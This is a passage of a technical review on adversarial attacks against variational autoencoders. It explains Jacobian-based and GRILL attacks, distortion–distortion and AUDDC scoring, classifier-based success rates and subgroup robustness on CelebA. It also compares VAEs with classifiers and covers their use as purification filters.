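Kuzina and colleagues simplify the search by replacing the encoder with a linear approximation. They start from the squared distance between the posterior means of the altered and the original input. For a small perturbation,

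$$\mu(x+\delta) \approx \mu(x) + J\delta$$

where J is the encoder Jacobian, the matrix that gives the rate of change of each code dimension with respect to each input dimension. Subtracting μ(x) leaves

$$\lVert \mu(x+\delta) - \mu(x)\rVert^2 \approx \lVert J\delta\rVert^2$$

and the attacker maximises the right-hand side subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

This is a standard problem in linear algebra. A matrix stretches vectors by a factor that depends on their direction, and the largest factor is its largest singular value. The perturbation that moves the code most points in the direction that J stretches most and has the largest allowed size. One way to find this direction is to take a random vector, multiply it by JᵀJ, rescale it and repeat, because each round increases the share of the vector that lies along the most stretched direction. For the toy model, J = (1, 5) and the largest singular value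 is √26. The worst perturbation of size 0.2 is (0.04, 0.196), which moves the code by 0.2 × √26 ≈ 1.02. The approximation is exact here because the toy model's encoder is linear.

The attack needs to compute the Jacobian only once per image. For the VAE that Kuzina and colleagues attacked, the Jacobian has 128 × 784 entries, or about 100,000. But it describes the encoder only near the original image. A larger perturbation may move the input to a region where the encoder behaves differently, and the attack cannot correct for this, whereas an ordinary gradient search recalculates the gradient at every step. The approximation also gives the same result for δ and −δ, although one of them may do more damage in a real VAE. And since J covers only the encoder, the attack favors perturbations that move the code far, even where this doesn't change the decoder's output. Multiplying J by the decoder's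 Jacobian would approximate the change in the output, but would take more computation.

Kuzina and colleagues attacked 50 Fashion-MNIST images and made six perturbations for each, because different starting points gave different results. The linear problem has only two best answers, δ and −δ, unless several directions tie. The results most likely varied because J stretched several directions by almost the same factor, in which case a search can stop at a mixture of them. The attacks also worked on VAEs trained with a heavily weighted KL term, which Camuto and colleagues had found harder to attack.

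### When small gradients hide a weakness

Every attack described so far relies on gradients. If the gradient is close to zero, the search barely moves, and a model may look robust only because the attack failed. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, argue that this happens in many autoencoders.

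They attribute it to ill-conditioned layers, whose weight matrices stretch some directions far more than others. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, so a layer that multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.001 has a condition number of 10,000. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the input by working backwards through the network, multiplying by each layer's weights in turn. The part of the gradient along the weak direction shrinks a thousandfold at this layer, and two such layers in a row can shrink it a millionfold.

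A layer that shrinks the gradient also shrinks the perturbation on its way forward, so in a linear network a small gradient correctly indicates a small effect. A small gradient hides a weakness only when the network is nonlinear and the perturbation has little effect near the starting point but a large one further away. Suppose the toy decoder returned (2, 0) for every code between 1.5 and 2.5, and behaved as before elsewhere. An output attack that started at (2, 0) would have a zero gradient and find no damage, even though the budget of 0.2 is enough to move the code to 3.02, where the output is (3.02, 0). A latent attack would easily find the input that produces this code because the encoder's gradient is unaffected.

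The method that Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues propose, called GRILL, combines distances measured throughout the network. An autoencoder with n layers can be split after any layer but the last, which gives n − 1 places to compare the altered input with the original. Let D_k be the distance between their internal values after layer k and D_out the distance between their reconstructions. The attacker maximises

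$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{out}}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} D_k$$

The gradient of this product has two parts:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \Big(\sum_k D_k\Big)\nabla D_{\text{out}} + D_{\text{out}}\sum_k \nabla D_k$$

If the decoder shrinks ∇D_out almost to zero, the gradients from earlier layers can still guide the search. The reconstruction distance continues to affect it because it multiplies those gradients.

The tests of GRILL mainly used universal perturbations, where a single perturbation has to work on every image, and measured the output distortion on 2,000 images for each attack. The models were NVAE, a β-VAE (which multiplies the KL term by a constant β), a TC-VAE (which also penalises dependence between code dimensions) and two autoencoders that are not VAEs: DiffAE, which uses a diffusion model as its decoder, and MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. The table gives the extra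 distortion from GRILL over the strongest ordinary attack, first without a defence and then with one that adjusts the code before decoding.

| Model | Ill-conditioning | Extra distortion, no defence | Extra distortion, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | severe, in many layers | 38 to 57% | up to 102% |
| DiffAE | severe, in the last encoder layer | 14 to 16% | up to 15% |
| TC-VAE | mild | up to 13% | up to 35% |
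| β-VAE | mild | about none | up to 78% |
| MAE | mild | about none | none |

Without a defence, GRILL's gains roughly follow the ill-conditioning, as the theory predicts. With the defence, the β-VAE no longer fits this pattern. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that the defence suppresses ordinary attacks more strongly than it suppresses GRILL because it works directly on the codes. If so, GRILL's advantage there would have little to do with the model's own layers.

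Decoding takes a lot of computation in NVAE and DiffAE, so the tests on the plain models included only latent attacks and GRILL, and both attacks ran only the encoder. The 38 to 57% gain is therefore over latent attacks, and there is no figure for output attacks. It is also unclear what replaced D_out, which is defined as a distance between reconstructions and so requires decoding.

The explanation for why the product works also has a gap. When ∇D_out vanishes, only the second part of the gradient remains, and there D_out multiplies every layer's gradient by the same number, so the direction is the same as for a plain sum of the D_k. Yet GRILL clearly beat that plain sum on NVAE and DiffAE. ∇D_out may have been small but still useful, or D_out may have given more weight to batches of images in which the damage was already large, since the optimiser averages gradients over successive batches.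 The product can also fail completely if the output has not moved at all, as in the toy with the flat decoder, because D_out and ∇D_out are then both zero and so is the whole gradient.

The experiments support the practical advice to try more than one loss before calling an autoencoder robust. Ordinary attacks levelled off early on NVAE and DiffAE, while GRILL reached much higher distortion with the same amount of computation per step. Using more of the possible splits also made the attack on NVAE stronger. GRILL's advantage was clearest for small perturbations, and the ordinary attacks matched it at larger sizes.

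### Searching without a starting image

All of these attacks alter a real image. An attacker could also start from random pixels and change them to increase the reconstruction error, ‖x − g(z)‖, with no original to stay close to. In the toy example, the error of any input is √26 |x₂|, so the gradient always points away from the first axis. The error grows from 0.51 at x₂ = 0.1 to 5.1 at x₂ = 1. As with the unlimited attack, the search continues until it reaches a limit, which for an image is the range of valid pixel values.

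The large error that such a search finds has two sources. The first is the distance from the input to the nearest image that the decoder can produce, which no choice of code could avoid. In the toy this is |x₂|. The second is that the encoder chooses a worse code than the best available, which raises the error in the toy to 5.1 |x₂|.

For random noise, most of the error is unavoidable. If each of a picture's 784 pixels is black or white with equal probability, returning a uniform grey image gives an error of 14. A linear decoder with a 20-number code can match at most 20/784 of the noise on average, or about 2.6%, so even the best possible code lowers the error only to about 13.8. This exact limit doesn't apply to neural networks, but a VAE trained on digits is unlikely to do much better. Noise is a trivial answer because almost any autoencoder with a short code will fail on it. It also falls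 outside Kos and colleagues' definition of an adversarial input.

Ranking a dataset avoids meaningless images, because every result is an image that somebody collected. One reconstructs every image in a large collection, sorts them by reconstruction error and looks at the worst. This needs no gradients, but it can find nothing worse than what the collection contains. The worst images may be unfamiliar to the model, or they may simply have more contrast and fine detail. For example, a VAE might blur a fine checkerboard of black (0) and white (1) squares to an even grey, with an error of 0.5 at every pixel. If the squares were two similar greys, 0.45 and 0.55, the same blurring would give an error of only 0.05. Dividing each error by the image's own contrast would give both images the same score.

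Ranking images by reconstruction error also does not identify the ones that are easiest to attack. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues compared each face image's clean reconstruction loss with the damage an attack did to it. Some of the worst-reconstructed faces, mostly of young people, had losses of 0.05 to 0.06 but damage scores of no more than 0.125. Some faces of older people had losses of only 0.02 to 0.03 and damage scores of 0.2 or more.

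### Damage across age and gender

In that study, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested whether attacks do more damage to some groups of people than to others. They used CelebA, whose 202,599 photographs are labelled by gender and by whether the person is young. These labels give four subgroups, the largest being young women and the smallest old women. The researchers trained three β-VAEs, with β set to 1, 5 and 10, and attacked 60 images from each subgroup using the code distance. They took the images from the training data, where they expected the models to be most robust. They deliberately made the perturbations strong enough to see, and normalised each altered image before encoding it so that the attack could not succeed through a change that normalisation would undo.

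At β = 1, the damage was greater and more variable for old people than for young people, and old women had the highest median damage. Setting β to 5 reduced the damage in every subgroup, but old women remained the least robust. At β = 10, the damage was about as bad as at β = 1. Subgroup size does not fully explain these differences, because attacks damaged images of women more even though women outnumber men in the dataset.

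To see what the damage did to the faces, they ran age and gender classifiers on the reconstructions. The table gives the age classifier's accuracy.

| Subgroup | β = 1, clean | β = 1, attacked | β = 5, clean | β = 5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 67% | 45% | 65% | 68% |
| Old men | 97% | 80% | 100% | 97% |
| Young women | 90% | 62% | 92% | 88% |
| Old women | 88% | 72% | 90% | 77% |

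They report that accuracy fell most for old women. This is true at β = 5 and β = 10, but at β = 1 it fell most for young women, from 90% to 62%. The numbers are also small. At β = 5, the attack reduced the classifier's correct answers by 8 out of 60 for old women and by 2 each for old men and young women, and increased them by 2 for young men.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues noticed that some attacked images of old people were reconstructed as young people. They plotted the codes of a few of these images with the nearest codes from each subgroup. The attack had moved the codes of old women among those of young women, and the codes of old men among those of young men or young women. They attribute this to the model being trained on too few old faces to arrange their codes smoothly, so that a slight shift in the code puts them among faces from the majority. The pattern is consistent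 with this explanation, but they chose the plotted examples because the reconstructions already looked young. They did not retrain the models on a balanced dataset, which would have tested the explanation directly.

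## How is the success of an attack measured when there is no right or wrong label?

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the predicted label. A targeted attack must make the chosen class the most probable, and an untargeted attack must make some wrong class more probable than the right one. Researchers can then report the share of images on which the attack succeeds, or the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Reconstructions have no such threshold, because they change continuously with the input, and there is no clear point at which the output stops being a bad copy of the original and becomes a copy of something else.

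A useful score also has to measure how much both the input and the output change. An attack shows little if it replaces the whole picture or leaves the output unchanged. Kos and colleagues point out that an attacker who needs only one image can look through the candidates and pick the best. Anyone who needs many images or wants to compare two models needs a numerical score.

### The distortion–distortion plot

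For each pair of images, Tabacof and colleagues plotted the result of every value of the penalty weight C that they tried. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues later named this graph the distortion–distortion plot. The horizontal axis shows how much the attacker changed the original, and the vertical axis shows how far the output still is from the target:

$$h = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert x_t - x\rVert}, \qquad v = \frac{\lVert \hat{x}_a - x_t\rVert - \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t\rVert}{\lVert \hat{x} - x_t\rVert - \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t\rVert}$$

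Here x is the original, x_t the target, x̂ and x̂_t the VAE's reconstructions of them, and x̂_a its output for the altered input. At h = 1 the perturbation is as large as the one that would turn the original into the target, so the attacker no longer needs to fool the VAE. At v = 1 the attack has brought the output no closer to the target. At v = 0 the output is as close to the target as the VAE's reconstruction of the target, which is normally the best the model can do.

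In the toy attack from (2, 0) to (−1, 0), the two points are 3 apart and both reconstruct exactly, so v is the distance from the output to the target divided by 3. With squared distances for both the loss and the penalty, C = 100 gives the point (0.04, 0.79), C = 26 gives (0.10, 0.50) and C = 1 gives (0.19, 0.04). All three lie on a straight line from (0, 1) to (0.196, 0). The line ends at 0.196 because the shortest perturbation that reaches the target has size 0.588, and 0.588 / 3 = 0.196. A larger perturbation cannot bring the output closer to the target, so the curve then stays at 0. Tabacof and colleagues call the corner where the curve reaches 0 the hinge, and use the distortion there as a measure of resistance.

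Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the hinge with the area under the whole curve, the AUDDC (area under the distortion–distortion curve). A higher area means a more resistant model. For the toy the area is a triangle:

$$\mathrm{AUDDC} = \tfrac12 \times 0.196 \times 1 \approx 0.10$$

On a straight line, the area is always half the hinge, so the two measures agree. Tabacof and colleagues found nearly straight lines in their experiments, but the area also works for a curve that bends or never reaches the target. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tried other summaries, including the slope of a line fitted to the points, and kept the area because it best matched their own visual judgement.

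The scale runs from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.5 already indicates a very resistant model. If the toy model gave x₂ no weight, the attacker would have to move x₁ by the full 3, the hinge would be at 1 and the area would be 0.5. An attacker can get about the same score on any reasonable model without computing a gradient, by gradually blending the original into the target. If the model reconstructs the blends faithfully, the output approaches the target as fast as the input does, which gives the diagonal line. If the model returns whichever of the two images the blend resembles more, the output switches about halfway, and the area is again about 0.5. A score far above 0.5 therefore suggests that the attacker's search failed.

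Normalising the axes has two drawbacks. First, the score does not show whether a person would notice the perturbation. An attack on the toy from (2, 0) to (1, 0) needs a perturbation of 0.196, a third of the earlier one, but it gets the same score of 0.10 because the target is three times closer. Second, the vertical scale becomes misleading when the model reconstructs the target badly. The toy returns the target (−1, 2) as (9, 0), which is 10.2 away, while the clean output (2, 0) is only 3.6 away, so the supposed best case is further from the target than the starting point. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning their models until the clean reconstructions looked good.

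### One score, two attacks

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues reported the resistance of their VAEs and of DRAW as AUDDC values in percent. They tested two VAEs and four versions of DRAW (1 or 16 steps, with or without attention). Each of these six models came in two code sizes, from 32 numbers in the smallest models for digits to 2,048 in the largest for faces. With three datasets and two attacks, this made 72 treatments. Each treatment used 20 pairs of test images, the same for all models on a dataset, and 51 values of C including zero. Because the VAE samples its codes, they averaged 128 runs for each value. In total, they plotted 73,440 points from about 9.4 million attacks.

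The table gives the average AUDDC over the three datasets, in percent. The 95% confidence intervals are at most 3 points either way.

| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

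DRAW with 16 steps and no attention looks three times as resistant as the fully connected VAE under the latent attack, but no more resistant under the output attack. The scores of 75 and 95 are far worse for the attacker than simple blending should achieve, so they mostly reflect a failed search.

A real attacker would use whichever attack works better, so the lower score in each row is the one that matters. On the lower scores, DRAW with attention and 16 steps leads the fully connected VAE by 22 points rather than 70. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also report an average over both attacks, which is 71 for this DRAW model and 26 for the VAE, but that average includes the weaker attack, which an attacker would not choose. Their conclusion that recurrence and attention both help still holds with the lower scores, but the gains are smaller. Attention adds 14 points with 1 step and 21 with 16,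 and going from 1 step to 16 adds 7 points without attention and 14 with it.

An AUDDC from one attack is only an upper limit on a model's resistance, since a better attack can lower it. The 47, which comes from the better of two attacks, is also only an upper limit.

### Reconstruct, re-encode, classify

Kos and colleagues restored a yes-or-no criterion by adding a classifier. They pass the altered image through the VAE, encode the output again, and give the new code to a classifier trained on codes. If ŷ is the resulting label, y the original's true class and y_t the target class, the two success rates over N altered images are

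$$\mathrm{AS}_{\text{ignore-target}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i], \qquad \mathrm{AS}_{\text{target}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_t]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first rate counts any change of class and the second only a change to the target class. Originals that already belong to the target class do not count.

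The extra pass through the VAE matters because the attacker has manipulated the altered image's code directly, so the classifier's label for that code is weak evidence about the output. When the classifier attack on MNIST targeted the digit 4, the classifier labeled the code 4 every time, but after the extra pass the targeted success rate was 0% for all nine source digits. Kos and colleagues found that the extra pass improved the classifier's accuracy on altered images by 60% on average.

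The rates also show differences between classes that an average distance would hide. With the same attack, 78% of the 1s turned into 0s, but only 1% of the 0s turned into 1s.

The classifier's mistakes cause errors in the score. In the attack aimed at 4, only 3% of the 5s counted as changed, although Kos and colleagues write that the reconstructions of these 5s looked like a 0 or a 3. Misclassification also seems to affect the score of a latent attack aimed at the code of one randomly chosen 8. Its targeted success rate was 0% for every source digit, and its untargeted rate was 100% for every source digit except 0, for which it was 0%. One would expect these rates if the attack worked perfectly and the classifier took the rebuilt 8 for a 0. The output attack, aimed at a single 8, scored between 92% and 100%.

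Class-based success rates need labels. The faces in CelebA have no natural classes, so Kos and colleagues judged attacks on that dataset by eye. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues object that the rates test whether the output belongs to the target's class, not whether it looks like the target. If the target is a particular image of a 4, any output that is a 4 counts as a success, however different it looks. The rates also ignore the size of the perturbation, so they mean little unless the distortion is reported too.

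### Similar images and distant codes

Kuzina and colleagues evaluated attacks on NVAE without labels, using MS-SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images at several scales. In a successful attack, the altered input stays similar to the original but their two reconstructions do not, and if there is a target, the output resembles the target's reconstruction. These similarities are easy to interpret, but they don't combine into a ranking. It is unclear, for example, whether an attack with an input similarity of 0.97 and a reconstruction similarity of 0.25 is better than one with 0.99 and 0.30. They also describe the result at a single limit on the perturbation, while the distortion–distortion plot covers a range.

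Their other measure, Ω, compares codes. It adds up the symmetric KL divergence between the posteriors of each altered input and its original:

$$\Omega = \sum_{x}\sum_{x_a|x} \tfrac12\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z|x_a)\,\|\,q(z|x)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z|x)\,\|\,q(z|x_a)\big]\Big)$$

A small Ω suggests a robust encoder. Kuzina and colleagues tested this on β-VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST, with β from 0.5 to 10, using 500 targeted attacks on 50 originals. Ω fell as β rose, so models with a heavier KL term looked more robust. But the altered inputs stayed just as close to the originals, and their reconstructions were still closer to the target's reconstruction than to the original's.

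This is probably because a heavier KL term pulls all posteriors towards the prior. Their divergence from the prior fell from 22.5 at β = 0.5 to 3.9 at β = 10. Posteriors close to the prior are also close to each other, so Ω would be small even for two unrelated images. Widening two posteriors also reduces the divergence between them even if their means stay the same, in which case a decoder that uses only the means returns the same outputs. Dividing Ω by the typical divergence between unrelated images in the same model would remove much of this effect.

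Ω can also mislead in the other direction, since it was highest for the eight-level attack on NVAE, the least successful of the four.

### Reference, perception and chance

The measures disagree in large part because they compare the output with different things. The table gives scores for three changes to the toy input (2, 0), whose clean reconstruction is also (2, 0).

| Altered input | Change to the input | Output | Output shift | Reconstruction error |
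|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.2) | 0.2 | (3, 0) | 1 | 1.02 |
| (1, 0.2) | 1.02 | (2, 0) | 0 | 1.02 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The output shift misses the second change, as the first section showed. It also counts the third as damage, although the model accurately reproduced an ordinary change to the input. Dividing the output shift by the change to the input separates the first row, with a ratio of 5, from the third, with a ratio of 1. A VAE that returned the same grey picture for every input would have an output shift of 0 under any attack, so it would get a perfect robustness score if the score used only the output shift.

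The distance between pixels is another source of error. Many papers report it as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

in decibels, where MSE is the mean squared error and a higher value means more similar images. Changing 1% of the pixels by 0.5 gives an MSE of 0.0025 and a PSNR of 26. Changing every pixel by 0.05 gives exactly the same figures, although the first change could be a small false object and the second a faint haze. The problem is practical in medicine. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes attacks that add false detail to scans. The networks there are not VAEs, but the measurement is the same. The altered and original inputs had a PSNR of at least 50, and the reconstructions dropped to around 40 or less. Even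 so, the reconstructions remained similar overall because the false detail covered only a small part of the image.

Averaging over random draws can hide what a receiver sees. If half the draws decode to the target and half to the original, the average distance to the target is about the same as if every draw decoded to an even mixture of the two. Kos and colleagues avoided this by decoding the posterior mean, but a system that samples its codes would not always return that output. Camuto and colleagues account for the randomness with r-robustness, which holds when the output is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of the clean one.

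### Measures in papers of 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on learned compression mostly report the change to the input and the change to the output separately. Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025), in *NIC-RobustBench*, a benchmark of ten types of codec, also use two combined scores. With C(x) for the codec's output and FR for any image similarity score, these are

$$\Delta = \mathrm{FR}(x, x') - \mathrm{FR}(C(x), C(x')), \qquad \delta_{\text{score}} = \mathrm{FR}(x, C(x)) - \mathrm{FR}(x', C(x'))$$

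where x′ is the altered input. The benchmark uses PSNR, MSE, MS-SSIM and VMAF, a learned measure of video quality, for FR. The first score, which Chen and Ma introduced for PSNR, is positive if the codec amplified the perturbation. With PSNR it reduces to

$$\Delta = 20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert C(x)-C(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

so it is the amplification on a logarithmic scale. The toy's worst-case factor of 5.1 gives about 14 decibels whatever the size of the perturbation. The second score measures how much worse the codec reconstructs the altered image than the original, and it ignores how visible the perturbation is. It can penalise a codec that removes the attacker's noise, because the cleaned output then differs from the noisy input. For codecs, an attacker can also aim to increase the file size, which Bychkov and colleagues measure in bits per pixel.

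*T-MLA* (2025), an attack on learned codecs, keeps the output's PSNR near 25 and raises the input's as far as it can. Attacks are therefore compared mainly on how well they hide their changes to the input, which is like comparing models along one horizontal line of the distortion–distortion plot. *T-MLA* also checks the altered inputs with LPIPS, which measures how differently an image-recognition network responds to two images. LPIPS and PSNR mostly agreed, but less well above a PSNR of 50, where LPIPS reacts to microscopic noise.

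Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues still score attacks on VAEs by the output shift under a fixed limit, and they run the attacks with several distances. They leave out the symmetric KL divergence because it only applies to probability distributions, and most layers of an autoencoder return plain numbers. Cosine distance, which other work uses on diffusion models, compares only the direction of two vectors, so it would give 0 for the toy example's shift from (2, 0) to (3, 0).

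Work on ordinary reconstruction quality uses a wider set of metrics. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025), which proposes a training method for VAEs, reports LPIPS, PSNR, SSIM and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on 55,000 images from two datasets. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images. A VAE that returned the same images in shuffled order would have a perfect FID, so FID cannot replace comparing each image with its reconstruction.

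Other recent papers define success in terms of the system that uses the autoencoder. Madden and colleagues count an attack on a codec as successful only if the compressed file matches the target's file in every bit. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer attack detectors that flag an image as AI-generated if an image generator's autoencoder reconstructs it unusually well. One of their attacks raises the LPIPS distance between the altered image and its reconstruction. They measure success by the fall in AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random generated image as more likely to be fake than a random real one. They chose AUROC because it needs no threshold, and these detectors come without one.

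An attack's success on another task can be a poor measure of its effect on the reconstruction. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked relatives of the VAE that encode an image as a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list. They scored the attacks mainly by the accuracy of classifiers and language models that use the tokens. They also judged the reconstructions by eye, and found that attacks that hurt classification about equally had very different effects on them. One tokenizer, TiTok, returned badly distorted images, while the subjects remained recognisable with another, FlexTok. Attacks aimed directly at a class label changed the label but left the reconstruction close to the original. Counting changed tokens was no better as a measure, because about 125 of the 128 tokens changed even in attacks that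 failed to change the classification.

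## Are variational autoencoders harder to fool than classifiers?

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example for a classifier looks almost the same as an ordinary input but gets the wrong label. If f(x) is the label for x, the attacker solves

$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

or, in a targeted attack, requires f(x + δ) to be a chosen label. Attacks on VAEs borrow the same search methods but differ in what they ask for.

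| | Classifier | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | a wrong label, or a chosen one | a bad reconstruction, or a chosen image |
| Size of the output | one score per class, so 10 for digits | a whole image, so 784 pixels for digits |
| Success | the highest-scoring label changes | no threshold, because the output changes gradually |
| Distortion needed | the smallest that changes the label | depends on how close to the goal the attacker wants to get |

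### A matched experiment

Tabacof and colleagues tested autoencoders on 25 image pairs per dataset, with 100 penalty weights per pair, and then repeated the experiment on classifiers. For the classifiers, they paired each original image with a wrong class, varied the penalty weight in nearly the same way, and recorded the probabilities of the original and wrong classes.

Distortions of the size that mislead classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged. For the autoencoders, the distance to the target followed the nearly straight lines described in the previous section, without the sudden drop that Tabacof and colleagues had hoped for. The VAEs were slightly more resistant than the ordinary autoencoders.

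Tabacof and colleagues converted the classifiers' probability p of the wrong class to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), and found that the logit rose in a nearly straight line as the distortion grew. The probability itself stayed low and then rose suddenly, which made the classifiers seem to behave quite differently from the autoencoders.

An example with two classes shows why. A classifier computes a score for each class and then normalises the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, usually with the softmax function:

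$$p_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{s_t}+e^{s_o}}$$

Here s_t is the score of the wrong class and s_o is the score of the original class. The logit of p_t then equals the gap s_t − s_o. Suppose the gap starts at −6 and rises by 20 for each unit of distortion.

| Distortion | Gap in scores | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 50% |
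| 0.4 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 98.2% |

Each step adds 2 to the gap, but the probability rises by less than 2 points in the first step and by 38 points in the fourth.

### Does normalisation help the attacker?

Tabacof and colleagues conclude that softmax normalisation helps the attack, because a proportional change in the logit becomes a much larger change in probability. This explains the confident wrong answers, but not why the label changes so easily, since softmax never changes the order of the scores. In the example, the wrong class overtakes the original at a distortion of 0.3 in both scores and probabilities, so removing the softmax would not make the classifier harder to fool.

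Normalisation can even hinder the attacker. At the start of the example, the probability rises at a rate of only 0.05 per unit of distortion while the gap rises at 20, so a search that followed the gradient of the probability would barely move. Attackers avoid this by using the logarithm of the probability or the scores themselves.

The MNIST autoencoders are another reason for doubt. Tabacof and colleagues treated each pixel of a digit as either black or white, so the decoder had to output a probability for each one, which normally requires a similar squashing of scores. The trade-off was still nearly linear. One likely reason is that the distance to the target is summed over hundreds of pixels, which do not all switch at the same distortion.

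A better explanation is that a label discards most of the information in the output. In the toy autoencoder, the output moves steadily as the perturbation grows, but a label that depends only on the output's sign switches suddenly, well before the output reaches the target. The same model therefore looks harder to fool when success means reaching the target than when it means changing the label.

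Published distortions don't show how large the remaining difference is. On MNIST, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that the median distance to a misclassified image was 1.1 for a plain classifier, counting the smallest perturbation that any of several attacks found for any wrong label. The latent attack by Kos and colleagues used a mean distortion of 2.96, but it aimed at a specific target and, with one fixed penalty weight, may have used more distortion than it needed.

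### Fooling the label without fooling the decoder

Kos and colleagues compared classifier labels with reconstructions for the same altered images. Their classifier attack on MNIST cut the accuracy of the small classifier that reads the codes to 1.98% when the target was 0, and to 0% for each of the other nine targets. But averaged over the 90 pairs of different digits, the reconstruction counted as the target digit in only about 22% of cases, as the original digit in about 48%, and as a third digit in the rest. When the attacker tried to turn a 1 into a 3, over 98% of the reconstructions still counted as a 1.

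These labels come from the same fallible classifier, applied after an extra pass through the VAE, so the percentages are approximate. Kos and colleagues conclude that the classifier is easier to fool than the generative model. That is true for this attack, but the attack's loss did not include the decoder. When they instead aimed the latent attack at the average code of each class, about 78% of the reconstructions were classified as the target digit, and the mean distortion was smaller.

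Still, if the reconstruction and the label both depend on the same code, fully controlling the reconstruction is at least as hard as controlling the label. An attacker who matches a target image's code gets both its reconstruction and its label, but different codes can give the same label.

### The case that VAEs are easy to attack

The comparison so far has covered targeted attacks, which are difficult to carry out. An untargeted attack on a VAE only has to spoil the output, just as an untargeted attack on a classifier only has to produce a wrong label. Kuzina and colleagues made almost invisible changes to images of faces, and the reconstructions no longer resembled the original reconstructions. Kos and colleagues interpreted their results as evidence that adversarial examples are a general weakness of neural networks. Schott and colleagues likewise regard a VAE's encoder as a network that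 an attacker can fool, and they did not use it after training.

These positions are compatible. An invisible change to the input can badly damage a VAE's reconstruction, but it usually can't make the reconstruction an exact copy of a chosen image. The claim that VAEs are harder to fool than classifiers holds when the attacker wants a specific image, but it is doubtful when the attacker only wants to damage the reconstruction.

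The early experiments also used very small models. Tabacof and colleagues used a fully connected network for MNIST digits and a convolutional one, with codes of 100 numbers, for SVHN house numbers. They found SVHN much easier to attack and expected larger, more complex models to be more vulnerable in general. Because both the data and the network differed, we can't tell from their experiment which was responsible. Later results fit their expectation, since NVAE, a much larger model, was vulnerable to much less visible changes. Some detectors rely on the reconstruction error of the autoencoders inside image generators. Before the attacks by Demchenko and colleagues in 2026, it was unclear whether anyone could manipulate this error.

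The result about logits should carry over best, because it follows mostly from how classifiers turn scores into probabilities. The near-linear trade-off is less certain to carry over. A small network's encoder may stay close to linear over the whole range of the attack, as it does in the toy model, but a deep network's may not.

### VAEs as filters in front of classifiers

If a VAE mostly ignores small perturbations, a defender might protect a classifier by giving it the VAE's reconstruction of every input. This is a form of adversarial purification, which *DBLP* (2025), a paper on a faster purifier, describes as transforming an altered input into something close to the clean one before classification.

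The toy autoencoder shows how this can work and how it can fail. Suppose a classifier outputs B when x₁ + 20x₂ is above 2.5 and A otherwise. It labels the input (2, 0) A, but a perturbation of 0.025, almost all of it in x₂, changes the label to B. With the autoencoder in front, the same perturbation moves the code only to 2.13, so the classifier receives (2.13, 0) and still outputs A. An attacker who knows about the filter can still change the label, but needs a perturbation of 0.098, about four times as large.

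Now suppose the classifier already ignores x₂ and outputs B when x₁ is above 2.5. Without the filter, fooling it takes a perturbation of 0.5. With the filter, it again takes only 0.098, about a fifth as much, because the encoder mixes x₂ into the code.

The attacker's knowledge of the filter therefore matters a great deal. *PurSAMERE* (2026), another paper on purification, distinguishes a grey-box attacker, who has the classifier but not the purifier, from an adaptive attacker, who has both.

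*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) tested filters on radio signals. The classifier identifies which of six modulation schemes (ways of encoding bits in a radio wave) produced a signal of 1,024 samples. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the signal in a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps within the same limit on the size of the change.

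They compared an ordinary VAE with a VQ-VAE, which has a discrete code. The VQ-VAE's encoder produces 64 vectors, and the model replaces each with an entry from a learned list of 128, usually one close to it. A small perturbation has no effect on the output if the model still picks the same entries. The same rounding could help an attacker on learned image codecs, where a nearly correct code was good enough.

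| Filter in front of the classifier | FGSM, limit 0.1 | PGD, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | not stated | about 33% |
| VAE | 84% | 54% |
| VQ-VAE | over 95% | over 95% |

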